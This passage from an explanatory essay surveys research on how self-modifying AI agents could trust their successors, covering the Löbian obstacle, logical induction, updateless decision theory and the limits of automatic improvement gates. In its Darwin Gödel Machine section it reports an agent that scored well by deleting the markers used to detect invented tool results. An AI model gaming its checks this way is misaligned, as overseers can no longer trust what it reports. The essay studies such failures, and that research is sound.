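The extra axiom does not introduce a contradiction if the original system is true of the ordinary numbers. The axiom has no effect when k is zero, so everything the extended system proves is true when k is zero. The axiom is therefore true when k is one, so everything the extended system proves is also true when k is one, and so on for each larger k.

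But A cannot prove that k is above zero, so as far as it can prove, "safe for k steps" might mean safe for no steps. We can see from outside the system that larger values also work, but A can't use that fact without running into the obstacle from Löb's theorem again. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not offer this as a realistic design, and it is hard to say what an agent would mean by believing something about k.

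### Assertibility in place of truth

Weaver suggests that an agent can conclude that its successor's theorems are *assertible*, meaning that somebody could give a perfect justification for asserting them, instead of concluding that they are true. His system includes the rule that if a sentence holds, it is assertible. It omits the reverse rule, and it does not assume that every sentence is either assertible or not.

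Weaver adds an axiom that all the other axioms of the system are assertible. If the premises of a modus ponens step are assertible, so is its conclusion. The system can therefore go through any proof line by line and show that the last line is assertible. It proves that everything it proves is assertible, including the statement that it is consistent. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the system cannot infer that a sentence is true from the fact that it is assertible.

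Weaver then changes the rule for action so that whatever an agent may do after proving a sentence, it may also do after proving that the sentence is assertible. The machine can now act on its assistant's report, because a proof in the system makes the sentence assertible. The new rule also covers the two cases that the simpler change left out.

Weaver's rule makes an agent with good axioms more capable, and adding it is safe if the original system is sound. Weaver proves that the enlarged system then never declares a false sentence of arithmetic assertible. Consistency is not enough, as he shows with Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. From that axiom, the enlarged system proves that 0 = 1 is provable, and so that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every other sentence then becomes assertible too, and a controller using this system could justify opening all the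 gates. Without the rule, the same false axiom would not have let the controller prove that every action was safe, so adding the rule can make an agent with bad axioms much more dangerous.

A successor that acts on its own is harder to approve, because the first agent has to accept every judgement it will make. Weaver allows for this by having each agent prove only that "it is assertible that" its action achieves the goal, with the quoted phrase repeated a certain number of times. Each agent's number of repetitions is one larger than its successor's, and the series of agents never ends. Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, so the symbols for these numbers have no definite values. Weaver thinks some such oddity is probably unavoidable unless one changes the problem.

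### Checking each of the successor's actions

The first agent, A, could instead let its successor, B, think but not act. B would send A each proposed movement of a gate with a proof that the movement is safe, and A would check the proof and then move the gate. A would not need to trust B, because it would have the checked proof itself. Weaver suggests that an agent that modifies itself could similarly restrict which parts of its program it is allowed to rewrite.

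Checking a proof is usually much quicker than finding one, so A may still benefit a great deal from B's intelligence. But A can never stop checking B's proofs. To replace its checking program with a better one, A would have to prove that the new program will approve only safe actions, which brings back the original problem. A also has to reject any plan whose proof is too long for it to read.

### The procrastination paradox

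It might seem simpler to give the agents the principle they lack and let them trust any proof in their shared system. The *procrastination paradox* shows what can go wrong. Suppose the controllers have to flush sediment from the reservoir once, on any day they like. A new controller takes over each morning, and each would rather wait if it can prove that the flushing will happen anyway. Today's controller reasons:

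1. If I wait, another controller will take over tomorrow.
2. It will either flush the reservoir or wait, and it will wait only if it has proved that the flushing will happen later.
3. Whatever it proves is true.
4. So the flushing will happen, and I can wait.

Every later controller can use the same argument to "prove" that the reservoir will be flushed, so none ever flushes it and the conclusion is false each time. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) showed in a model based on formal logic that naive designs either allow this endless delay or prevent an agent from approving even plainly safe changes to itself.

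Stuart Armstrong and Benja Fallenstein found, more generally, that if each system in an infinite series can prove that the next one's theorems are true, then none of them is sound about the natural numbers. This explains why Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could not easily remove the false theorem about set theory from their infinite series.

A comment on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* attributes the paradox to the argument's missing starting point. The controllers' argument shows that the reservoir will be flushed if some later controller has a good reason to expect it, but no controller has one. A deadline would provide that reason. If the last controller takes over on Friday, it must flush the reservoir itself, so Thursday's controller can safely wait, and so can Wednesday's. The commenter did not see why the paradox implied any further problem.

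Valuing earlier success more can also create a deadline. Suppose flushing the reservoir after n days is worth 0.9ⁿ, and the controllers must achieve a value of at least 0.5. A delay of six days is acceptable, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, but seven is too long. This doesn't suit every goal, because someone who wants a civilisation to survive indefinitely may not think any fixed number of years would be nearly as good.

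Parametric polymorphism also blocks the paradox. If the controllers have to prove that the flushing will happen within k days, they can't justify waiting, because waiting fails when k is zero and they can't rule that out. This prevents them from waiting even when it would be harmless. The argument that worked for safety fails here because it relied on every action being trivially safe for zero steps, and a task does not get done in zero steps by itself.

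### Whether trust needs a proof

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the whole difficulty comes from a bad definition of trust. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent trusts another only if it can formally prove that the other's conclusions will be true. But an agent that uses a logic L to make decisions already expects L's conclusions to hold in the world, and this expectation doesn't come from a proof in L. According to the post, the agent should therefore expect the same of conclusions that any other source proves in L. In the discussion, the post's defender adds that an agent can test its logic by observation and change it if the conclusions turn out to be false.

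A commenter replied that this only gives the agent a new system, L′, consisting of L and the belief that L is sound. The agent can now trust others that use L, but it still doesn't believe that L′ is sound. In the reservoir example, A could approve B if B used only L. But if B had to approve a third controller in the same way, it would need L′, which A would have no grounds to trust, so the descending series remains, with one more system at the top.

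The post's defender answered that B's beliefs don't matter as long as it produces valid proofs in L, so B could even use an inconsistent system in private. This is right if B is an assistant that gives A its proofs, but not if B replaces A and uses its other beliefs to choose further successors. One critic later conceded that he was wrong to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable, and noted that the original paper claims only that Löb's theorem *seems* to present an obstacle.

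The post is persuasive about ordinary trust. Engineers rely on arithmetic without having proved it sound, and it would be odd to require more of an AI system. An agent can build a track record for its logic through observation, but that record has limits. Checking predictions about gates and water levels would reveal many faults in S, but it would provide less evidence about a much more capable successor's decisions in situations that no controller has met. An agent might settle for strong but uncertain evidence. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust* that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason with probabilities, as Armstrong had pointed out in 2013.

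### From proofs to benchmark tests

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, an agent that may rewrite any part of its own program, but only after finding a proof that the change will increase its expected success. If its axioms are true, it never makes a change that it should have expected to be harmful. But it may wait a very long time for a proof, and a change that affects how it will judge later changes raises the same question of trust as a successor does.

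*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a machine must also miss infinitely many good changes. To prove that a new program is better, the machine may have to prove that the old one fails at a task. A program can fail by running forever, and no fixed proof system whose theorems are true can prove that every such program runs forever.

In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues built the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which uses tests instead. It keeps a collection of programming agents that all use the same fixed language model. It repeatedly picks an agent, has it rewrite its own code, and tests the new version on programming problems. New versions that still work join the collection, including some that score badly, because they may lead to better ones later. The best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults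 to repair, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages.

These improvements are large, and they required no proofs. But tests can be wrong or easy to cheat. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they had not run. One agent scored well by removing the markers used to detect invented results.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of SWE-bench, and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Leading models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September. A system that selects its successors by such a test may reject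 good ones and keep others that have only memorised the answers.

### What no automatic test can guarantee

Better tests would help, but Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic test can be perfect for every possible change. They define a gate as a program that always returns a decision on whether to replace one program with another. A perfect gate would accept every improvement and nothing else.

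For simplicity, say that a program is good if it eventually prints 1 and bad otherwise. Start with a bad program, and propose a replacement that works like this:

- It runs the gate on itself.
- If the gate accepts it, it prints 0.
- If the gate rejects it, it prints 1.

Programs can refer to their own code, so for any gate that decides whether to accept a replacement program, one can construct a replacement that is bad if the gate accepts it and an improvement if the gate rejects it. The gate must therefore either accept a bad program or miss an improvement.

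Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem, which established in 1953 that no program can decide every question about what other programs do. They go further and show that the gate fails even if it only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, and even if it can read the code that generates the list. Randomizing the verdicts does not help if the gate must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every case. Keeping the gate secret makes the bad case harder to find but does not remove it. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, but they do not show that the person will judge correctly.

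A gate can be perfect if it judges programs only by what they do within a time limit and there are finitely many proposals. It can then run them all. The self-referring program no longer defeats it, because that program would have to run the whole gate within its own time limit.

But now the gate measures only performance within the time limit, and repeated improvements by this measure can make the system worse. Moser and colleagues describe a series of programs that become faster at some tasks while losing the ability to do others. With six tasks, the series looks like this:

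| Version | Tasks solved in time | Tasks solved too slowly | Tasks failed | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every change because the timed score rises each time, even though the true score falls by half. This happens without anyone trying to cheat. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally retesting with a longer time limit, which would reveal the slow successes that later versions had lost.

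In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can tell from a system's current safety whether it will still be safe after its next modification. A more capable supervisor would not solve the problem, because someone would have to verify the supervisor too. He infers that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that verifiably safe general AI is therefore impossible.

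The theorem rules out a single method for verifying every system, but engineers need to verify only the system they are building. No program can decide for every program whether it will halt, yet programmers regularly prove that particular programs do. A designer could also allow only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita counts this as giving up some generality, which is fair, since such a system would have to reject safe changes that it could not prove safe. The theorem does not show whether that loss would matter in practice.

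### Passing on a faulty goal

Even if researchers find a satisfactory way for an agent to trust its successors, it would show only that each generation reasons faithfully from the assumptions it inherits. Those assumptions could still be false, and the agents would pass on a faulty goal as reliably as a good one. Suppose the reservoir's engineers defined a flood as a reading above four metres on a certain gauge, but the gauge stands upstream of the point where the river bursts its banks. The first controller will prove that its actions keep the reading low, and it will approve a successor that does the same. Later generations may become very good at keeping the reading low while the town floods.

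## Trusting one's own future judgement by degrees

An agent that acts only on proof cannot approve a successor that reasons as it does, because of the Löbian obstacle. People rarely demand proof that their own future judgement will be right. A doctor who orders a scan expects to know more tomorrow and plans to act on what she thinks then, although she cannot prove that she will be right. Can an agent partly trust itself in this way without contradiction, and when is it reasonable to do so?

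### Van Fraassen's reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person should defer to the probabilities she expects to hold later. If P₀ stands for her probabilities today and P₁ for her probabilities at some later time, his *reflection principle* is

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

The employer in the earlier example has a confidence of 0.8 that her bookkeeper is honest. Checking his accounts will either raise her confidence to 0.95 or lower it to 0.2, but her expected confidence after the check is still 0.8, just as Roxanne's expected confidence in her gauge stayed at 0.5. If the employer learned only that she would end up at 0.95, she should move to 0.95 at once.

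A Bayesian satisfies the principle if she is certain that she will update correctly on true evidence. This includes the employer whose likelihoods were the wrong way round. She expects a mismatch with probability 0.65, which would raise her credence to about 0.98, and a match with probability 0.35, which would lower it to about 0.46. The weighted average is again 0.8, apart from rounding. She trusts her later judgement as much as the first employer does, although the evidence will mislead her.

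The principle fails when a person expects her judgement to get worse. David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who knows she is about to take it should not treat being 99 per cent sure tomorrow as evidence that she can fly. In William Talbott's example, which involves no drug, a man remembers that he had spaghetti for dinner tonight. In a year he will have forgotten, and will give it a probability of perhaps 0.1, because he has spaghetti about one night in ten. He has no reason to lower his probability now.

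Van Fraassen compared a person's opinions to promises. Someone who says "I am sure of this, but I may well doubt it tomorrow for no good reason" is rather like someone who makes a promise and adds that he will probably break it. The comparison has some force for a person who is making up her mind, but the man with the spaghetti is fully committed to his belief and knows that he will forget it. Most philosophers therefore limit the principle to cases where the person expects to gain true evidence, lose none, and reason properly from it.

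That limit makes the principle harder to use in a self-audit, because the agent has to judge which of its future states will be good ones. The pilot who may suffer from hypoxia can do this before take-off, but only because she already knows what altitude does to people. She can decide not to rely on her judgement about her fuel at high altitude, however sure she feels.

### Probabilities that describe themselves

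To state its trust in itself formally, an agent needs a language that can describe its own probabilities, but such a language also allows paradoxes. Let L be the sentence "my probability for L is below 0.8", and suppose the agent always knows its own probabilities exactly. If its probability for L is below 0.8, it is certain that L is true, so its probability for L is 1, which is a contradiction. If its probability for L is 0.8 or more, it is certain that L is false, so its probability for L is 0, which is also a contradiction.

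In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a slightly weaker requirement that an agent can meet. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

*if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.*

The agent can now give L a probability of exactly 0.8. It must be certain that its probability for L lies between 0.79 and 0.81, between 0.7999 and 0.8001, and so on. But the rule's inequalities are strict, so it never applies to an interval that starts or ends at 0.8, and the agent need not be certain which side of 0.8 its probability is on. It can be 80 per cent confident that its probability is a tiny amount below 0.8, which matches the probability it gives L. If the rule used "less than or equal to", the agent would have to be certain that its probability was at least 0.8, and the contradiction would return.

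The agent is therefore slightly wrong about its own probability for L, which is exactly 0.8. It thinks this probability is most likely just below 0.8, an error smaller than any fraction it can name.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosted the workshop where the four worked on the result, presented it as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a language cannot define its own truth. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) says the framework appears to be the first to define truth expressively enough for an agent reasoning about itself. Philosophers have also tried to keep exact self-knowledge but restrict where it applies. *How to express self-referential probability* argues that the principle of self-knowledge needs a truth predicate, so that an agent must be certain of its probability only when a statement of that probability counts as true.

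Christiano's group proved their result with a fixed-point theorem. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* notes that the proof shows that suitable probabilities exist, but not how to compute them. The requirement also concerns only what an agent thinks about its present probabilities. It gives the agent no reason to expect those probabilities to be accurate or its later ones to be better.

### A market in mathematical claims

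Ordinary probability theory cannot represent an agent that improves its opinions just by thinking. If A implies B, the agent must give B at least as much probability as A. An agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of every theorem that follows from them, even before it has proved any.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent without this unlimited knowledge. Each day the agent assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, while a slow *deductive process* lists more and more theorems of a system such as Peano arithmetic (PA). The paper treats each probability as a price. If the agent gives a sentence a probability of 0.5, anyone may buy or sell a share in it for 50 cents. A share is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

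Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. On day 10 the deductive process lists the sentence as a theorem. Before that, the trader could have lost at most $4.50. By day 100 the trader has paid $50 for shares worth $100, and its profit keeps growing. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are limited. Each day, they value its holdings under every assignment of truth and falsehood that fits the theorems listed so far.

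A trader can profit even from sentences that nobody will ever settle. If the agent prices "PA is consistent" at 20 cents and "PA is inconsistent" at 30 cents, the trader can buy ten shares in each for $5. One of the two sentences is true, so the shares are worth $10 in total either way.

A *logical inductor* is an agent whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to choose its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Traders must also react smoothly to prices, so a tiny change in price cannot make one switch from buying to selling. This matters for sentences like L because a trader that bought whenever the price was below 80 cents and sold otherwise would leave no stable price. A trader that shifts smoothly from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. When a logical inductor is given a new sentence of this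 kind each day, its probabilities for these sentences approach 0.8.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm for computing such prices. It works in three parts:

- One part gives each trader a budget, so that no trader can lose more than a fixed amount.
- Another combines the trades into those of a single firm, which would exploit the market if any efficient trader could.
- The last part sets each day's prices so that the firm can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. On day n, the most it can gain is 1/2ⁿ dollars.

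Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, the firm never gains more than a dollar in total. It therefore cannot exploit the market, and neither can any efficient trader.

### What a logical inductor expects of itself

A logical inductor satisfies a version of van Fraassen's principle. Its current probability for a sentence, conditional on its later giving that sentence a probability above p, is at least about p.

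To state this in symbols, take a list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, …, one for each day, that an efficient program can write out. Let Q be the probability that the inductor will give φₙ on some later day. Let T be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Let S be a switch that is 0 when Q is at most p, is 1 when Q is above p by more than some small margin, and rises steadily in between. If Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, then

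Eₙ(T × S) ≳ p × Eₙ(S).

The symbol ≳ means that the left side may be smaller than the right, but only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows.

Suppose p is 0.95, and the inductor now gives φₙ a probability of 0.3. It expects a 0.2 chance of later becoming more than 95 per cent sure of φₙ so, ignoring the small margin, Eₙ(S) = 0.2. Apart from the shrinking error, Eₙ(T × S) must be at least 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. The inductor therefore thinks that if it does become that confident, φₙ has a probability of at least 0.19/0.2 = 0.95. This leaves at most 0.3 − 0.19 = 0.11 for the cases where φₙ is true and it does not become that confident. The chance of it not becoming that confident is 0.8, so φₙ then has a probability of at most 0.11/0.8, or about 0.14.

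The switch has to rise gradually because some sentences are paradoxical. Suppose φₙ is "my later probability for φₙ will be below 0.5". If the inductor learned that its later probability would be 0.5 or more, it should conclude that φₙ is false. A sudden switch at 0.5 would wrongly force it to trust its later self in this case.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as strong trust in the inductor's own reasoning. The trust is strong partly because the theory rules out the cases that trouble van Fraassen, such as being drugged or forgetting evidence. An inductor's later probabilities are by definition those that the same algorithm will compute with more time and more theorems, and the inductor retains everything the deductive process has listed.

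### Confidence in consistency

A logical inductor also comes to trust the axioms it receives. Choose any rule f that a computer could follow, such as f(n) = 10ⁿ. If PA is consistent, the inductor's probability on day n for

*PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer*

approaches 1 as n grows. By day 20, this sentence covers proofs of up to a hundred billion billion symbols, which no deductive process could have checked one by one by then.

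The inductor learns this from experience. Suppose it kept pricing sentences of this kind below 90 cents. A trader could buy a share, wait until the deductive process had checked all the proofs of that length, collect a dollar and buy again. The trader would gain at least 10 cents each time without ever risking more than a dollar, so it would exploit the market. To avoid this, the inductor has to raise its prices before the checks are complete.

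This does not contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which concerns what PA can prove about proofs of every length. If PA is consistent, it can rule out a contradiction of any particular length by calculation, as it can for each number on Artemov's list. The inductor assigns high probability to these results before the calculations are done. Its probability for the unlimited statement "PA is consistent" settles strictly between 0 and 1, because PA can neither prove nor refute that statement. Even a high probability would not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because confidence is weaker than proof.

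An agent that assumed every system was consistent until someone found a contradiction would also come to trust PA. Logical inductors do better because they can learn to distrust inconsistent systems early. If an efficient program produces a list of inconsistent systems, the inductor's probability that the nth system is inconsistent approaches 1, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long for anyone to have found by day n.

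But the inductor cannot examine its own axioms in the same way. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the axioms are consistent. If they are not, the deductive process will eventually list theorems that cannot all be true. After that, no consistent assignment of truth values is left for valuing a trader's holdings, so no trader counts as exploiting the market, and any prices satisfy the definition of a logical inductor.

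Axioms that are consistent but false are no easier to detect. Suppose the inductor receives the theorems of PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". In the limit, it becomes certain that PA contains a contradiction, as it becomes certain of every theorem. But it also learns to expect that a search through PA's proofs up to any length it can compute will find none.

The guarantees also apply only in the limit. An inductor would still count as a logical inductor if someone replaced its first million days of prices with nonsense. An agent that knows it is a logical inductor therefore doesn't know whether its probabilities are any good yet. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently and cannot choose which questions are worth thinking about.

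### When an agent has no wish to rewrite itself

Trust affects action when an agent can change its own program. Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. They study *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An agent that follows this theory chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before seeing its present evidence.

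Their example is a game with someone who can predict the agent perfectly. The predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $100, but only if it would have paid him after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse, because paying would then only lose it $10. Before the toss, it would therefore want to rewrite itself to pay. An updateless agent pays anyway, so it has no reason to rewrite itself. It acts on its earlier probabilities, whereas van Fraassen asked people to defer to their later ones.

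In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete *policy*, which specifies an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that a policy's value depends only on the agent's resulting behaviour. This is because for every policy that involves rewriting the agent's program, another produces the same behaviour without rewriting it. They find the result unsatisfying, since the agent has worked out everything in advance and has no later judgement left to trust.

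The other version chooses one action at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it gives a probability of q to pressing red on the other occasion, then red is worth 5q and green is worth 10(1 − q). It will press red whenever q is above two-thirds, though it would do better to make itself press green both times. Demski and colleagues show that the agent has no strict preference for modifying itself if five assumptions rule out such problems:

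- **Limited self-modification.** Each modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force it to make further modifications.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Forcing a later action is worth exactly as much as behaving the same way outwardly and choosing that later action anyway.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** The agent values "I will take whichever action is best" at least as highly as the best specific combination of actions it can find.
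- **Action coordination.** It is certain that the later action that looks best by itself is also part of the best combination.
- **Knowledge of decision procedure.** It is certain that it will choose by this same rule, though it need not know which action the rule will select.

For example, suppose a reservoir controller can rewrite its program tonight so that it will open gate 2 if the water is high tomorrow. It estimates that opening gate 1 would be worth 7 and opening gate 2 would be worth 9, so forcing itself to open gate 2 is worth 9. By the third assumption, it must value leaving the decision until tomorrow at 9 or more, so it gains nothing by rewriting its program.

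Now suppose the controller thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will make a mistake tomorrow and open gate 1. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8, so the controller would rather decide tonight. The third assumption excludes this controller. Demski and colleagues consider the assumption rather strong and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The assumption also excludes the kind of doubt that might lead an agent to audit itself. A controller whose estimates are all wrong can still meet all five assumptions, and will then see no benefit in changing.

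The proof also needs an agent that can estimate its own estimates. Christiano's probabilities would allow this but are not feasible to compute. Logical induction also allows it, but a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, so an agent that acts on its earliest opinions would be relying on its worst ones. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to behave as if it had updated unless it has a good reason not to. They have conjectures about how to achieve this, but no theorem yet.

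*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to weaken the troublesome third assumption. The weaker version allows the agent to undervalue its later choices, as the doubtful controller does, if the average shortfall disappears as the agent learns. Demski's own follow-up, *Communication & Trust*, written for the 2025 ILIAD conference, changes how the theory treats modification. The earlier paper treated self-modifying actions separately and assumed they always work. In the newer one, any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning, as a robot might damage its circuits by crossing a wet floor. This brings the theory closer to van Fraassen's difficult cases, since taking a drug is also an action that may disrupt later judgement.

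### Trusting a different reasoner

By 2026 Demski had put less emphasis on perfecting decision theory and turned to a question closer to current AI development. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he now uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent the progress of AI, and asks when the first should trust the second.

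Garrabrant and colleagues' work suggests part of an answer. They compare a logical inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many remarkable claims from Srinivasa Ramanujan, often without proofs. If an efficient procedure produces only theorems, the inductor learns to believe each new one promptly, however long its proof. Humans might similarly come to trust an AI system whose claims kept passing their checks.

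This works less well when nobody can check the claims. Two logical inductors that receive the same theorems will agree in the limit about everything those theorems settle, but they may converge to different probabilities for a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Many questions about value may be more like that sentence than like Ramanujan's claims. The comparison with Hardy also assumes that the inductor can generate the claims itself, but people may be unable to generate the output of a much more capable system themselves.

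### Estimates in place of proofs

A logical inductor forms its probabilities by learning which strategies make money, without giving a reason for each probability. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a method that works from explicit arguments and is still open to revision. They call it a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess.

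Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime. If we presume that whether x is prime has nothing to do with whether x + 2 is, about one pair in 85 should be twin primes, so we should expect roughly one between 10,000 and 10,100. By the same reasoning, we should expect about as many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime. That estimate falls to zero once someone points out that one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

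A proof system has to be right every time, and Löb's theorem prevents it from proving in general that whatever it proves is true. An estimator may be able to trust itself more fully because it only has to expect its errors to balance out. In 2024 Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues proposed that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If G(Y) is its estimate of Y from some set of arguments, then its estimate of the error Y − G(Y) from the same arguments should be zero. If the estimated error were 3, for example, the estimator should already have added 3 to G(Y).

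No known estimator has even the basic properties that Christiano, Neyman and Xu want. For example, an estimator should give the same answer when someone repeats or rearranges the arguments, and it should ignore irrelevant ones. They also do not expect every valid argument to improve an estimate. Suppose a first guess is correct only because it leaves out two effects, one that adds 10 and another that subtracts 10. An argument that accounts for only the first will make the guess worse. An estimator could therefore rely on its later estimates on average, but not at every step.

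Even perfect trust of this kind would leave some errors undetected. Before anyone mentions even numbers, an estimator expects its prediction about consecutive primes to be too high as often as too low. The prediction is far too high, but the estimator can discover this only when it receives the argument about even numbers or counts the primes.
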